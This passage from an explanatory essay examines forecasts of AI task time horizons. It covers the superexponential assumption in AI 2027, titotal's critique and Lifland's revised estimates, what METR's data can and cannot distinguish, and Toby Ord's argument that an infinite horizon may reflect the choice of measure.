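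The reply hardly reduces the forecast's uncertainty, because nobody doubts that the horizon was nearer to 15 minutes than to 15 nanoseconds. The date depends on the doubling time and on how fast it shrinks. The forecasters' 80% range for the doubling time was 2.5 to 9 months, which by itself puts the date when the horizon becomes infinite 25 to 90 months away. How fast the doubling time shrinks matters just as much, and titotal complained that the original model fixed this rate at 10% without explaining why or allowing for any uncertainty.

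| Each doubling, compared with the last | Infinity, if the first takes 4 months | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|
| 30% shorter | 13 months | Lifland's intuition about tasks of weeks to years |
| 15% shorter | 27 months | caption of a graph published with *AI 2027* |
| 10% shorter | 40 months | the original model |
| 8% shorter | 50 months | central estimate in the later model |
| 1% shorter | 400 months | an example Lifland gave in 2026 |

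The graph in the second row circulated widely as the forecast's prediction. The model hadn't produced it, as Lifland confirmed to titotal.

He arrived at the 30% by asking himself how much harder it is to go from one-week tasks to four-week tasks than from one-year tasks to four-year tasks. He did this without looking at what his answers implied for the curve. The same exercise gave 7% for shorter tasks. His intuition therefore doesn't fit a constant rate of shrinkage, but AI Futures Project found no better curve that was equally simple.

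### Why the horizon might become infinite

One of the forecasters' two main arguments for a superexponential curve was that each doubling of task length requires fewer new skills than the last. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require many separate pieces of knowledge, but someone who can complete a thousand-year project already knows how to plan, break up work and correct mistakes, and needs little else for a two-thousand-year project. titotal doubted that this applies to language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples and tutorials for short tasks than for long ones.

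The other argument rests on the definition of the horizon. METR's researchers pointed out that an AI has an infinite horizon if it can complete every task that human experts can, with at least the required success rate, because there is no task length at which it falls short. If such an AI arrives at a finite date, the curve must have a vertical asymptote. titotal called an infinite horizon unreasonable because it would mean a task that takes a person infinitely long. But the definition requires only that success never falls below the set rate, however long the tasks get.

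Whether that will happen is less obvious. An AI that is better than people at everything could still make occasional mistakes, and a longer task offers more opportunities for them. AI Futures Project considers this possible but unlikely. The project requires the AI to work at least as fast as a person, so longer tasks also allow more time for second attempts. For example, programmers who think a hundred times as fast as normal could make a hundred independent attempts at a task. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and they can tell when one has worked, they succeed 87% of the time. However, recognising success is the hard part of many long projects.

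Even if the horizon eventually becomes infinite, it could grow exponentially until shortly before then. The argument implies that the curve must steepen at some point, but AI Futures Project admits that the argument doesn't show when. It is an extra assumption that the doubling time starts shrinking today and shrinks at a constant rate.

In the later model, horizons depend on effective compute rather than calendar time, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next doubling takes 0.4 orders of magnitude of effective compute and each later one takes 8% less than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 0.4/0.08 = 5 orders of magnitude. That takes four years if effective compute grows by 1.25 orders of magnitude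 a year, and eight years if it grows half as fast. Slower investment can therefore delay the date. Lifland expects investment to slow within a few years unless AI has automated much more work by then. He now puts about 90% of his weight on superexponential curves, with a wide range of steepness.

So he became more confident of the shape while his dates moved later. Correcting the errors that titotal and another critic found, along with a few smaller changes, moved the simple model's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's estimates. One error was a bug in how the model calculated AI's own contribution to research. titotal had noticed that the model, when run backwards, implied that progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters put the speedup from AI over that period at 3 to 30%.

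### What METR's data can decide

METR's data show rapid growth but aren't enough to tell which curve it follows. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives time horizons at a 50% success rate of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The doubling time was about 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

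Doublings have clearly become faster, as they would on a superexponential curve. But a single change from a slow exponential to a faster one in about 2024 would produce the same three numbers. METR's original report suggested that such a change could have come from companies starting to train models specifically to carry out long tasks, which might give a one-time boost. AI Futures Project agrees that the recent speedup is weak evidence for superexponential growth, and relies instead on the arguments about skills and infinite horizons.

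titotal made the problem visible by fitting two superexponential curves to METR's eleven data points, each with three adjustable numbers. On the data, the curves are almost indistinguishable. One of them becomes infinite before 2030, while the other has a horizon of only a few months in that year. AI Futures Project liked this demonstration and said it would have been at home on its own blog.

With more data, we should be able to tell the curves apart, but perhaps not in time. Leaving aside its extra allowance for AI that speeds up research, the original forecast used an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months.

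| | Exponential | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| After 2 years | 10 hours | 38 hours |

After one year, the curves differ by 21%. This difference would be hard to detect, since a correction to METR's method in March 2026 lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). After two years the curves differ nearly fourfold, but one of them is then far above 16 hours, where METR warns that measurements with its current tasks are unreliable (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026). METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", and a lower bound can't show whether doubling times are still getting shorter.

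Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to test because METR times skilled people on many of them. The times also come only from people who succeeded, so they don't reflect how many people failed. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, gives the example of a task that only one person in ten thousand can do in an hour. An AI that succeeded at such tasks 30% of the time would have a 50% horizon below one hour, even though it would be far better at them than most people.

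### When the infinity belongs to the measure

Whether growth is exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a rise of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. If a program gains 50 points a year, its rating grows linearly, while its odds of winning grow exponentially, at 33% a year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that neither is the one true description.

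A curve with a vertical asymptote still has one after this change of scale. The logarithm of 1/(10 − t) still goes to infinity at t = 10, though it climbs much more slowly. It is 4.6 when a hundredth of a unit of time is left and only 13.8 when a millionth is left. If a quantity exceeds every finite level before some date, so does its logarithm, and Osgood's test therefore gives the same result for both. The same holds for any two measures if each grows without bound whenever the other does.

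But an infinite value on one measure can correspond to an ordinary value on another measure that has a maximum. Toby Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe reliability. Suppose a machine fails at random, on average once every M hours. The chance that it completes a one-hour job without failing is e^(−1/M). In the next table, M is 10 divided by the number of years left before some date.

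| Years left | Failures per hour | Mean time between failures | One-hour jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 hours | 61% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 hours | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 hours | 99% |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | 100% |

The machine's time between failures follows a hyperbola with p = 2 and reaches infinity at a finite time. Over the same period, its failure rate falls to zero in a straight line and its success rate rises to 100%. The machine does not improve explosively, and its last improvement, from 100 hours between failures to infinity, raises the success rate by one percentage point. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where an infinity in the original equations turned out to come from the choice of coordinates.

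A time horizon is a similar measure. If an AI makes fatal mistakes at random in the same way, it completes a task of T hours with probability e^(−T/M), so its 50% horizon is 0.69 × M and its 80% horizon is 0.22 × M. Both become infinite if the mistakes stop. If the failure rate halves at regular intervals, as it might if each new model removed half of the remaining mistakes, the horizon grows exponentially but stays finite. So the dispute about the shape of the horizon curve is partly about whether mistakes disappear or only become rarer.

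This may not matter much in practice. On the *AI 2027* curve with a first doubling of 4 months, an AI with random failures would fail about once an hour at the start and once every 2,000 working years after 36 months. It would make no difference to users if the AI stopped failing altogether four months later.

An infinite horizon could therefore happen, unlike an infinite population, but it would mean much less than infinite intelligence. Ord points out that the AI might still be poor at learning from few examples or at original work, because METR's tasks don't test for these. Other systems might solve harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power. According to AI Futures Project, if a horizon measures how long people need for a task, an AI has an infinite one as soon as it can do everything people can do. If it measured the difficulty of the tasks instead, there would always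 be harder ones.

Progress in the same AI systems can follow curves of different shapes, depending on the measure. AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by a constant amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, but expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially and become infinite. A system's time horizon could therefore become infinite while its score on the index rose by a few points.

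Ord also doubts that longer horizons would do much to shorten the generation time. A horizon measures how long a task an AI can complete, not how fast it works. An AI that never makes a mistake would still have to wait for its successor's three-month training run.
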